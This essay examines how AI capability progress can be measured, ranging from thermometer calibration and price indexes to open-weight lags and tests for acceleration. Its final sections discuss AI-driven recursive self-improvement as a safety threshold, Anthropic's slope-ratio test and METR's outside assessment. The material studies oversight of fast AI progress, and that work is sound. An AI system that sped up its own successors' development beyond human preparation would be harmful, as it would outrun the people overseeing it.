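Early makers of thermometers marked the liquid's height in freezing and boiling water, then divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees. The readings between those marks depended on the liquid. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang reproduces a nineteenth-century comparison in which alcohol read 44 and water 26 when mercury read 50. If a bath warmed from 0 to 50 and then to 100 on the mercury thermometer, the alcohol thermometer would have risen 44 degrees and then 56, and the water thermometer 26 and then 74. Nobody could check which liquid expanded evenly without a thermometer they already trusted.

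Even the fixed points on a thermometer were hard to establish, because the temperature of boiling water depends on air pressure and on the vessel. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above the water instead. The Swiss physicist Jean-André De Luc tried to choose between liquids for thermometers by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water, which should give the temperature halfway between. Mercury's reading came closest to that temperature, but his test assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree.

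In the 1840s, Victor Regnault avoided this assumption by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air of different densities. Such disagreement was a good reason to reject an instrument, although agreement didn't prove that its degrees were equal.

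William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, so that it didn't depend on any particular fluid. On the scale he proposed in 1848, each degree would yield the same amount of work from a given amount of heat. In 1854 he replaced it with the scale physicists still use, which closely matches the air thermometer. In modern terms, the 1848 scale is the logarithm of the 1854 one, so even with a good theory, physicists had to choose what counts as an equal step.

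AI has many measures of capability that disagree, but no fixed points to calibrate them against and no accepted theory of capability. Human performance is a poor fixed point because it depends on which people the researchers hire. Benchmark questions are also poor fixed points because they get easier once they leak into training data. But researchers can already apply Regnault's test for thermometers by building the same kind of index from different benchmarks and checking whether the distances between models stay the same.

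### Tying children's test scores to adult lives

Economists who study childhood want to know whether help at age four does more good than help at age twelve. Test scores alone can't answer this, because a point at one age may not equal a point at the other. In *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (2010), Cunha, Heckman and Schennach treated each skill as a hidden quantity that several tests measure with error. They expressed the skill in terms of an adult outcome, such as years of schooling, which has the same unit whatever the child's age when tested.

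A simple version of the method replaces each score with the average outcome of the children who earned it. If children who scored 40, 50 and 60 went on to complete an average of 11, 12 and 14 years of school, the gain from 50 to 60 counts twice as much as the gain from 40 to 50.

Bond and Lang later used this approach on the reading gap between Black and white children. Before they corrected for measurement error, the gap in predicted schooling widened, as it had on the published scores. But young children's scores are noisy, and noise pulls the average outcomes of high and low scorers together. If the true gap were always one year of schooling, and noise shrank it by half in kindergarten but only by a fifth in third grade, it would seem to grow from 0.5 to 0.8 years. After the correction, the gap was large from the start and roughly constant.

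Tying a score to an outcome such as earnings still leaves a choice of how to measure that outcome. Suppose three successive scores correspond to average adult earnings of $20,000, $30,000 and $42,000. In dollars, the gains are $10,000 and then $12,000, so progress speeds up. In the natural logarithm of earnings, the gains are 0.41 and then 0.34, so it slows down. A tax office has reason to count dollars, while someone who thinks an extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor family has reason to prefer the logarithm. People can debate that choice by asking what the money is for, which they can't do with points on a reading test.

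### Computing power

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is how many times as much training compute developers would have needed to get the same result without it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 to compare techniques applied after training, such as better prompts and access to tools. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

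Ho and colleagues used the same idea to measure progress over time. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the return to compute and b the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The uncertainty is very large, from 1 to 50, mainly because the families disagree about k. The original Llama models imply a factor of 5, Llama 2 a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20.

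Tying the score to compute can't yet confirm that AI progress sped up in 2024. With k fixed at 0.168, the slopes that Ho and colleagues found before and after their break correspond to compute growing 8-fold and then 60-fold a year. But the formula only converts index points into logarithms of compute at a constant rate, so any distortion in the points remains.

Testing for this inflation would require measuring k separately at low and high capability. If newer benchmarks had inflated the later scores, a given increase in compute should raise scores more at high capability, so k should be higher there. In the Llama data, k is instead lowest for the most capable family, at 0.12 for Llama 3.1 compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the others. This is only weak evidence against inflation, because Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate and all three families came out before the first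 reasoning models.

Compute also fails as a unit for measuring improvements that no amount of it could match. For example, web search lets a model report today's news, which a model trained only on last year's text couldn't do however large it was.

### Time saved in controlled trials

In a controlled trial, researchers decide at random who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare how long the work takes. Peng and colleagues (2023) had programmers write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. In a 2025 trial at METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. AI made the developers 19% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

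These trials used different programmers, tasks and tools, so their results don't form a trend or show that AI got worse. Measuring a trend requires repeating the same trial with newer systems. METR later tried this and estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time, with a margin of error from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. By then, though, many developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and METR concluded that its figures were unreliable and probably understated the time saved. The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work without it, so this way of measuring progress is likely to fail when progress is fastest.

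As with the clerk's forms, the verdict on speed also depends on whether one counts the time saved or the output per hour.

### The price of a fixed result

METR (2026) describes several ways to compare AI systems by cost. One is to choose a target score and divide what it costs a person to reach it by what it costs an AI system. This ratio remains useful even when AI is cheaper than people at every score. Another way is to count the dollars saved.

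These two measures can give different answers about the speed of progress. Suppose a person charges $500 for a piece of work, and the AI price falls from $20 to $2 to 20 cents in successive years. The ratio of the human price to the AI price rises from 25 to 250 to 2,500, while the saving rises from $480 to $498 to $499.80. By the ratio, AI gets ten times better each year, but a customer with one job to do saves almost nothing more after the first year.

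*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

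In Epoch AI's 2026 report *The Plunging Price of Thought*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated an even faster fall in price. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance on five benchmarks and found that the price had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The price of one level of performance on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

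The price of each level falls fastest when the level is new. It drops by 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (about 5-fold a year). Anyone who follows the price of a single level will therefore see a slowdown, even if every new level gets cheaper on the same schedule as the last. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* repeats one explanation from the report, that a new capability commands a premium until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall may therefore come from shrinking profits rather than better technology.

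The price of reaching a fixed score also can't be measured until some model reaches that score. Meanwhile, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, they found that progress at a constant cost was only about half as fast as progress with no limit on cost.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a more favourable result for time horizons. It counted a task only if the AI system could complete it for less than a set fraction of what a person would charge. Doubling times stayed similar as that fraction fell from 1/4 to 1/32. This is compatible with the GPQA result, because a limit tied to human pay allows more spending on longer tasks, while GPQA questions stay the same size.

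### When the price depends on the score

A price index for the whole market can't follow one score, because models of every level are on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated each model's capability from 64 benchmarks, with a method much like Epoch's, and fitted

ln p = α + βθ + δ_t

where p is the posted price per token, θ the model's capability, β the extra price that goes with extra capability, and δ_t the price level in month t for a model of constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, δ fell by 0.51 a year, which is a 40% fall in price. The average posted price rose slightly over the same period, by 0.07. The whole decline came from the other term, because buyers got more capable models for about the same money, and the regression values that improvement at 0.58 a year.

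| Study | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score, at the best available prices | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark score, from the cheapest model | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Estimated capability, per token, across the market | 1.7-fold |

The results differ partly because the studies cover different periods and performance levels. Zhu's figure also leaves out changes in how many tokens a task takes.

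More importantly, Zhu's figure depends on the spacing of the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that link older and newer models worked differently for models released in different years, possibly because they had leaked into training data. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without them, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998). But with the capability estimates taken at face value, the yearly fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%, because β halved. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for errors in the estimates, the fall shrank from 40% to 29%, which could be due to chance. This is close to Regnault's test, and the scale did badly, because two versions that rank the models almost identically may differ by half in how much a given distance on the scale is worth.

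All of the decline in Zhu's index came in 2025, and the index rose slightly in the first seven months of 2026. The decline may not have stopped as abruptly as this suggests, because half of it came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The margins of error for the monthly rates of change in 2025 and 2026 just overlap.

The price per completed task would be a better anchor than the price per token, since customers want finished work. Zhu's three estimates, all running to July 2026, differ even in direction. The price rose at an annual rate of 36% in the series starting in April 2025 and 120% in the one starting in September 2025, but fell at a rate of 38% in the one starting in March 2026. All three margins of error include both a rise and a fall, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version. The main problem is that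 Zhu had the number of tokens each model uses only for the summer of 2026 and had to apply it to all earlier months. Monthly counts would fix this for future data.

### Revenue, and whether money is the least bad measure

Revenue reflects what customers choose to buy and doesn't depend on a benchmark. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. These figures cover only one date, and it takes at least three to tell whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

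Revenue can also move in the opposite direction from the amount of work customers get. If the price of a task falls tenfold and customers buy five times as many tasks, revenue halves. If they buy thirty times as many, revenue triples.

There is still a good case that economic measures are the least bad ones available. People understand what it means if unemployment doubles, but it's unclear whether anyone should care that a model has reached 300 on the ECI. The price people will pay for an upgrade also shows what it is worth to them, even if nobody can say how much more intelligent the new model is.

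Economic results can arrive long after the technology. The historian Paul David described a gap of about forty years between the first electric power stations and the surge in American factory productivity in the 1920s, because owners had to redesign their factories first. The spread of a technology can also make its total value accelerate, even when its value to each user rises steadily. If AI's value to each firm that uses it goes from 10 to 11 to 12 while the share of firms using it goes from 5% to 10% to 20%, the total value per hundred firms goes from 50 to 110 to 240. The second gain is more than twice the first.

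Subsidies also distort the record. A developer that sells below cost to win customers makes AI look cheaper than it is, and may raise prices when its investors want profits, even if capability hasn't fallen. Zhu warns that posted prices may be far from costs, and has no data on the discounts that large customers negotiate.

Economic measures are the best evidence that AI's effects on the economy are speeding up, because delays and adoption are part of those effects. They are much weaker evidence that the systems themselves are improving faster. Giving old and new models the same set of jobs would be more convincing evidence of that, especially if researchers recorded both the full cost of an acceptable result and the hours of human correction. Adoption wouldn't affect the results, and using the same computing prices throughout would remove most of the effect of subsidies.

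## Comparisons that need no scale

Some comparisons need no scale because they use only dates and the order of scores. If a record passed one level in March and a higher one in November, the rise between them took eight months on every scale, because rescaling changes the numbers assigned to the levels but not the dates.

But a single duration doesn't show acceleration. On Epoch's index, the frontier took nearly eight months to go from o1 to GPT-5 and about eight and a half to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. To tell whether that was a slowdown, we would have to compare the sizes of the two steps, which requires a scale. We can't time the same stretch twice, because the frontier crosses each level only once.

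### Groups that cover the same stretch

Anyone who follows a leader covers the same stretch later. In schools, each year's class learns to read after the one before. In AI, closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, usually lead. The followers include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and models small enough for a laptop.

Suppose three groups reach the levels of two old models, P and Q, on these invented dates.

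| Best models of each kind | Reached P | Reached Q | Months from P to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | January 2022 | January 2024 | 24 |
| Open-weight | January 2023 | July 2024 | 18 |
| Small enough for a laptop | January 2024 | January 2025 | 12 |

The laptop models went from P to Q in half the time the closed models took. Rescaling the measure cannot change that, because both groups covered the same interval, however large it is.

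The comparison requires P and Q to mean the same thing for every group. If the test questions leaked before the laptop models came out, those models could have reached Q's score without the matching ability. Followers also have advantages that the leaders lacked, such as published methods, cheaper chips and the leaders' own outputs to learn from. The table therefore shows that catching up got faster, but progress at the frontier may not have.

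### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best-studied comparison of this kind. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months on its index for January 2023 to October 2025, and found a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

To get the second figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It estimated the index many times from random redraws of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. This procedure uses only the order of the models within each redraw, so rescaling the index would leave the lag at four months. But rescaling could change the average gap in points, which went from about 7 to 8.

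The 5% rule favors open-weight models. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. Six months fits the gap in points better, since 8 points is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The rule also makes the lag depend on the index's precision, because a noisier estimate is more likely to come out ahead in 5% of the redraws by luck.

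There is more than one way to measure a lag, even with exact scores. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index and seems to have been the first such model to beat GPT-5's 150. Users of open-weight models had waited more than eight months for GPT-5's level. But no model had passed 151.6 until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, so by that measure Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind the frontier. Epoch measures lags in the second way.

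Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the seven-month lag as weaker evidence because it has fewer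 simulated networks than short tasks.

These lags cover only levels that open-weight models have already reached. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Leaving out the levels that open-weight models haven't reached yet may make the typical lag look too short.

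Lags also vary with the level of capability and the skill measured. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML. DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after o1-preview but didn't fully catch up with it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a general index. It scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, while the best closed model had reached 60. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and, in October 2026, six to seven months on an index of cyber skills.

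### What a longer lag means

For any two levels P and Q,

lag at Q − lag at P = (followers' time from P to Q) − (leaders' time from P to Q)

A lag that grows from three months to five means that the followers took two months longer than the leaders to cover the same stretch of progress. This is true on every scale, but it doesn't show which group changed speed. The leaders may have sped up, or the followers may have lost access to chips and slowed down. Both may also have slowed down, the followers more so.

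A constant lag behind the frontier doesn't show whether the frontier is speeding up or slowing down. If open-weight developers copied every advance exactly four months later, the lag would stay at four months whether the frontier was speeding up, advancing steadily or barely moving.

The rise in Epoch's estimate of the lag, from three months to four, is weak evidence even that followers fell further behind. It compares an average over almost three years with one over five months, and the choice of rule changes the second average by two months. On Epoch's definition, the lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so a short average depends heavily on the timing of releases. AISI's estimate of the lag fell, but it covers only cyber skills, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other capabilities.

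### Counting records and leaders

Counting how often a new model sets a record also avoids choosing a scale, but the count depends on how developers divide their progress into releases. A developer that improves its system steadily for a year sets twelve records if it releases a version every month, but only one if it releases once at the end of the year.

More releases produce more records even without any progress. Suppose every model's score is a random draw from the same pool. The tenth model then has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, because each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. In general, the expected number of records among n models is

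1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is 2.9 for ten models and 5.2 for a hundred.

Counting changes of leader has the same weakness. If two developers improve at the same steady rate and take turns releasing models, each better than the last, the lead changes with every release. That is four times a year if each developer releases two models a year, and 24 times if each releases one a month. The higher count doesn't mean that either developer is improving faster.

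### A sudden change of slope

As we saw with Epoch's index, a smooth rescaling can't remove a sudden change of slope, so the frontier's own record can sometimes show a change of speed without a second group. The size of the change, as a ratio, stays the same too. Suppose the slope of the score y changes from y'₋ to y'₊ at the level y₀, without a jump. After a smooth rescaling z = g(y), the two slopes are g'(y₀)y'₋ and g'(y₀)y'₊, so

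z'₊ / z'₋ = y'₊ / y'₋

If progress doubles in speed at the break on one scale, it also doubles in speed on every smooth rescaling g where g'(y₀) isn't zero, because g'(y₀) cancels from the ratio of the two speeds.

We can't measure slopes at a single instant from real data. The next table uses a score that rises by 2 points a year until it reaches 100, then by 4 points a year. It shows the ratio of average speed after the break to average speed before it, for records of different lengths.

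| Years of data on each side | Original score | Score squared | Logarithm of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 1.15 |

The choice of scale makes little difference with one year of data on each side of the break, but it makes a large difference with twenty years on each side, because most of the data then come from levels far from the break.

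Epoch's record-setting models up to December 2025 came about three months apart, and at 8 points a year the index rises 2 points in that time. Epoch's error range for GPT-5 spanned 12 points, from 146 to 158. Estimating the slopes therefore takes a long run of data before and after the suspected change in pace, and over such a long period the choice of scale matters again.

The result also fails if the scale has a seam at the level of the break, such as one left by a wave of new benchmarks. Then g has one slope below y₀ and another above it, and

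z'₊ / z'₋ = (g'₊ / g'₋) × (y'₊ / y'₋)

A seam where g'₊/g'₋ is 2 makes steady progress look as if it suddenly doubled in speed.

Models that trail the frontier can help reveal a seam in the scale, because a seam lies at a particular level, while a change in the world happens at a particular date. Suppose the frontier's trend bends at level y₀, and open-weight models reach that level a year later. If their trend doesn't bend there, a seam is an unlikely explanation for the frontier's bend. If it does, the test is inconclusive, since the open-weight models may have copied whatever made the frontier speed up.

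When the score jumps, as Epoch found it did when reasoning models arrived, the slopes before and after the jump are at different score levels, so g' no longer cancels exactly. The jump would still appear on any smooth scale, but its size would depend on the scale.

### Comparing two groups over time

A comparison group can also show how fast a group would have progressed without an intervention, such as a new way of teaching. Economists often use difference-in-differences for this, subtracting the average change in a group that the intervention didn't affect from the average change in the group that it did. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two averages would have changed by the same amount without the intervention.

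What counts as "the same amount" depends on the scale. Suppose an ordinary school has four pupils, and a school with a new reading programme has two who start at higher levels.

| Score in autumn | Score in spring, ordinary school | Score in spring, new programme |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | – |
| 30 | 45 | – |
| 40 | 50 | 52 |
| 50 | 55 | 56 |

The average gain is 10 points in the ordinary school and 9 in the school with the programme, so difference-in-differences suggests that the programme lowered its pupils' average gain by one point. If we square every score, the average gains become 762.5 and 870, and the programme seems to have helped.

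*Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models* (Athey and Imbens, 2002) proposes an alternative, called changes-in-changes, that compares pupils who start at the same level. In the ordinary school, the pupil who started at 40 finished at 50 and the one who started at 50 finished at 55. Without the programme, we would therefore expect the pupils who started at 40 and 50 in the other school to finish at 50 and 55 too. They finished at 52 and 56, which is better at both ranks on any scale that preserves order.

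The method doesn't need to track individuals. If F₁(y) is the share of the ordinary school's pupils who score y or less in autumn, and F₂ is the same share in spring, the expected spring score for an autumn score of y is

F₂⁻¹(F₁(y))

One finds the rank that a score of y would have had in the ordinary school in autumn, then takes that school's spring score at the same rank as the prediction. Rescaling changes every score, including the predicted one, but the ranks stay the same. The size of the improvement in points still depends on the scale. Athey and Imbens contrast their method with one that matches pupils by rank within their own school and adds the ordinary school's gain at that rank. Adding the gain makes the result depend on the scale.

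Changes-in-changes assumes that a score depends on a hidden trait and the date, by a rule that is the same in both groups and gives higher scores to pupils with more of the trait. The trait can be distributed differently in the two groups, but its distribution within each group must not change over time. In Athey and Imbens's example, workers' abilities stay the same while employers start to pay more for ability. The ordinary school must also have pupils at the levels where the other group's pupils start.

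For AI developers, the trait might be each developer's resources, and the rule would describe what those resources can achieve at a given date. The method would then require the spread of resources to stay the same within each group, closed and open-weight. That is hard to believe while some developers are rapidly increasing their spending.

Ordinary difference-in-differences can also give an answer that holds on every scale, but only under strict conditions. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) showed that parallel trends hold under every rescaling essentially only if the population consists of one group in which treatment is random or as good as random and another in which the distribution of outcomes doesn't change over time.

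The formula for renumbering happiness answers multiplies each step between values by the share of people above it, which helps to explain why the conditions are so strict. For the averages to move in parallel whatever the sizes of the steps, the share above every level must change equally in both groups. Suppose the share of pupils above 60 rises from 50% to 65% in the ordinary school. If the share in the other school started at 90%, it would have to reach 105%, which is impossible. A pass-fail test avoids the problem because it has only one step.

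*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, concludes that these conditions probably fail in most settings where researchers use it. The survey adds that researchers often have no obvious reason to use, say, insurance rates rather than their logarithms.

*A simple distributional difference-in-differences estimator for univariate and bivariate outcomes* (2024) instead applies a link function to the share of people below each level and assumes that the result changes equally in both groups. With a logistic link, the share of pupils above 60 in the second school would rise from 90% to about 94%, rather than to an impossible 105%. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect this assumption, but a different link could give a different answer.

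### Growth to infinity

Ord found that the most extreme claim about AI progress, that capability could grow to infinity by a finite date, depends much less on the choice of scale than claims of acceleration do. He calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A rating and its logarithm are similar, but time between failures and percentage reliability are not, because reliability cannot exceed 100%. If one measure grows to infinity by a finite date, so does every measure similar to it.

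The proof extends the point about crossing times. If capability A grows at a rate f(A), a small rise of dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to go from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Let B = g(A) be a similar measure. Switching from A to B multiplies both a small rise and the rate of growth by g'(A). This factor cancels when we divide the rise by the rate to find the time taken, so each step takes as long as before and the total time is unchanged. For example, if A grows at the rate f(A) = A² from a starting value of A₀, it reaches infinity after a time of 1/A₀. On the logarithm B = ln A, the growth rate is e^B and the time to infinity is e^(−B₀), which is also 1/A₀.

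Rescaling a measure can change whether its growth is faster than exponential. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential. Its logarithm would grow as 0.05t², which is slower than an exponential. Neither version would reach infinity at a finite date.

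No record of progress so far can show that capability is heading for infinity, because the integral covers every level up to infinity. Growth might follow A² over the whole measured range and slow to an exponential just above it. Ord concludes that finite measurements can neither confirm nor rule out growth toward infinity without strong assumptions about the shape of f.

He also considers AI systems that improve in separate rounds, with each system building the next. If each round adds only a finite amount, capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds finish by then. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, they all finish within four years. If no round can take less than a month, at most twelve can finish in any year, so capability stays finite on every similar measure.

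## Using measured acceleration as a safety threshold

AI developers have begun to use the pace of progress to decide when their systems need stronger safeguards. They worry about the loop in Ord's study, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, because dangerous capabilities could then arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold based on this pace. Roughly, Anthropic reaches the threshold if AI doubles the pace of AI progress and the doubling lasts.

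A capability index can show whether the pace of progress has doubled and, given enough time, whether it has stayed doubled, but not whether AI was the cause. Even the doubling is hard to establish, because we can often be fairly sure that progress sped up without knowing whether it did so by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic measures its pace of progress with its own version of the ECI, the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic splits the scores at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three split points for Mythos Preview.

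| Model at the breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The same scores put the pace exactly at a twofold threshold, just below it or far above it, depending on where the second line starts. The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later one is unstable because it is fitted to a few models released close together.

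If the later line joins only two models, released two months apart, and the second model's score is 3 points too high, the slope is 18 points a year too steep. That adds 1.2 to the ratio if the earlier slope was 15 points a year. With six months between the models, the same error adds only 0.4. Errors of this size are likely for Mythos Preview because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure its ability precisely.

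The test also excludes any model that doesn't set a record. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend that preceded it, and that Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, scored about 1 point above that same trend. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, its return to the old trend didn't change the ratio.

### Whose trend did Mythos Preview break?

Soon after the release, Benjamin Todd noticed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that on Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview seemed to represent six months of progress in two, while on Epoch's index it seemed to be on trend. Epoch hadn't published an official score at the time, so the comparison on its index relied on outside estimates of about 161.

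Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics had more influence at the top of Epoch's. But a reader commented under the essay that both charts used Anthropic's scores, and that the second only converted them to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. If the reader is right, the two indexes never conflicted, and a different mix of tasks can't explain the different answers.

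The choice of comparison models can raise the slope ratio even when the frontier hasn't sped up. Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might simply have caught up. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year and a developer that trails it by 5 points catches up in four months. The developer gains 10 points in that time, or 30 a year, so its slope ratio is 2.

Todd also considered whether an unusually large training run explained the jump. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, so it was probably a much bigger model. A developer can't enlarge its models that quickly every time, so if this explanation were right, progress would not continue at that pace. Todd thought that a large training run, and also a fluke or catch-up, were each more likely than a feedback loop.

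### An outside team at Anthropic

METR looked more closely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

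METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's broader conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

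The choice of models and methods changes the estimate about as much as the statistical error does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic may have been unusually far behind in 2025, in which case part of its speed-up was catching up and 1.4 is nearer the truth. Or other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the old trend too high and the estimated speed-up too small.

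According to thezvi, adding newer internal models raised Anthropic's earlier figure from about 1.7 to 1.9. People who see only public models could reasonably conclude that there was one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Adding internal models also requires dating every model in the same way. If a developer releases its models three months after finishing them, and an analyst uses release dates for the old models but completion dates for the newest, a year of steady progress will seem to take nine months, which alone gives a ratio of 1.33.

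Epoch's public frontier had risen at a steady 15 points a year until June 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the record to 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. Epoch's trend implied about 168 for that date, with 174 at the upper edge of the margin of error. The public record may be starting to accelerate too, but one release isn't enough to tell.

Unequal index points are a bigger problem for a threshold than for the claim that progress sped up. By the earlier break-even check, later points would have to be worth only about half as much as earlier ones to cancel the acceleration METR measured, but they would have to be worth just 5% more for the ratio to reach 2. Nobody knows what a point is worth to within 5%. METR gives reasons for errors in both directions (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). The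 AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where progress may be faster than elsewhere, but its growth has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

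Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this drawback in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it applies most strongly to the evidence needed to check whether the company had crossed its threshold. McCandlish promised a further report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

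Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

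### Why the cause needs separate evidence

A model's score reflects all the research that went into building it, whether people or AI did it. When Mythos Preview rose above the trend, Anthropic attributed the gain to human researchers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration it measured, but thought other causes unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

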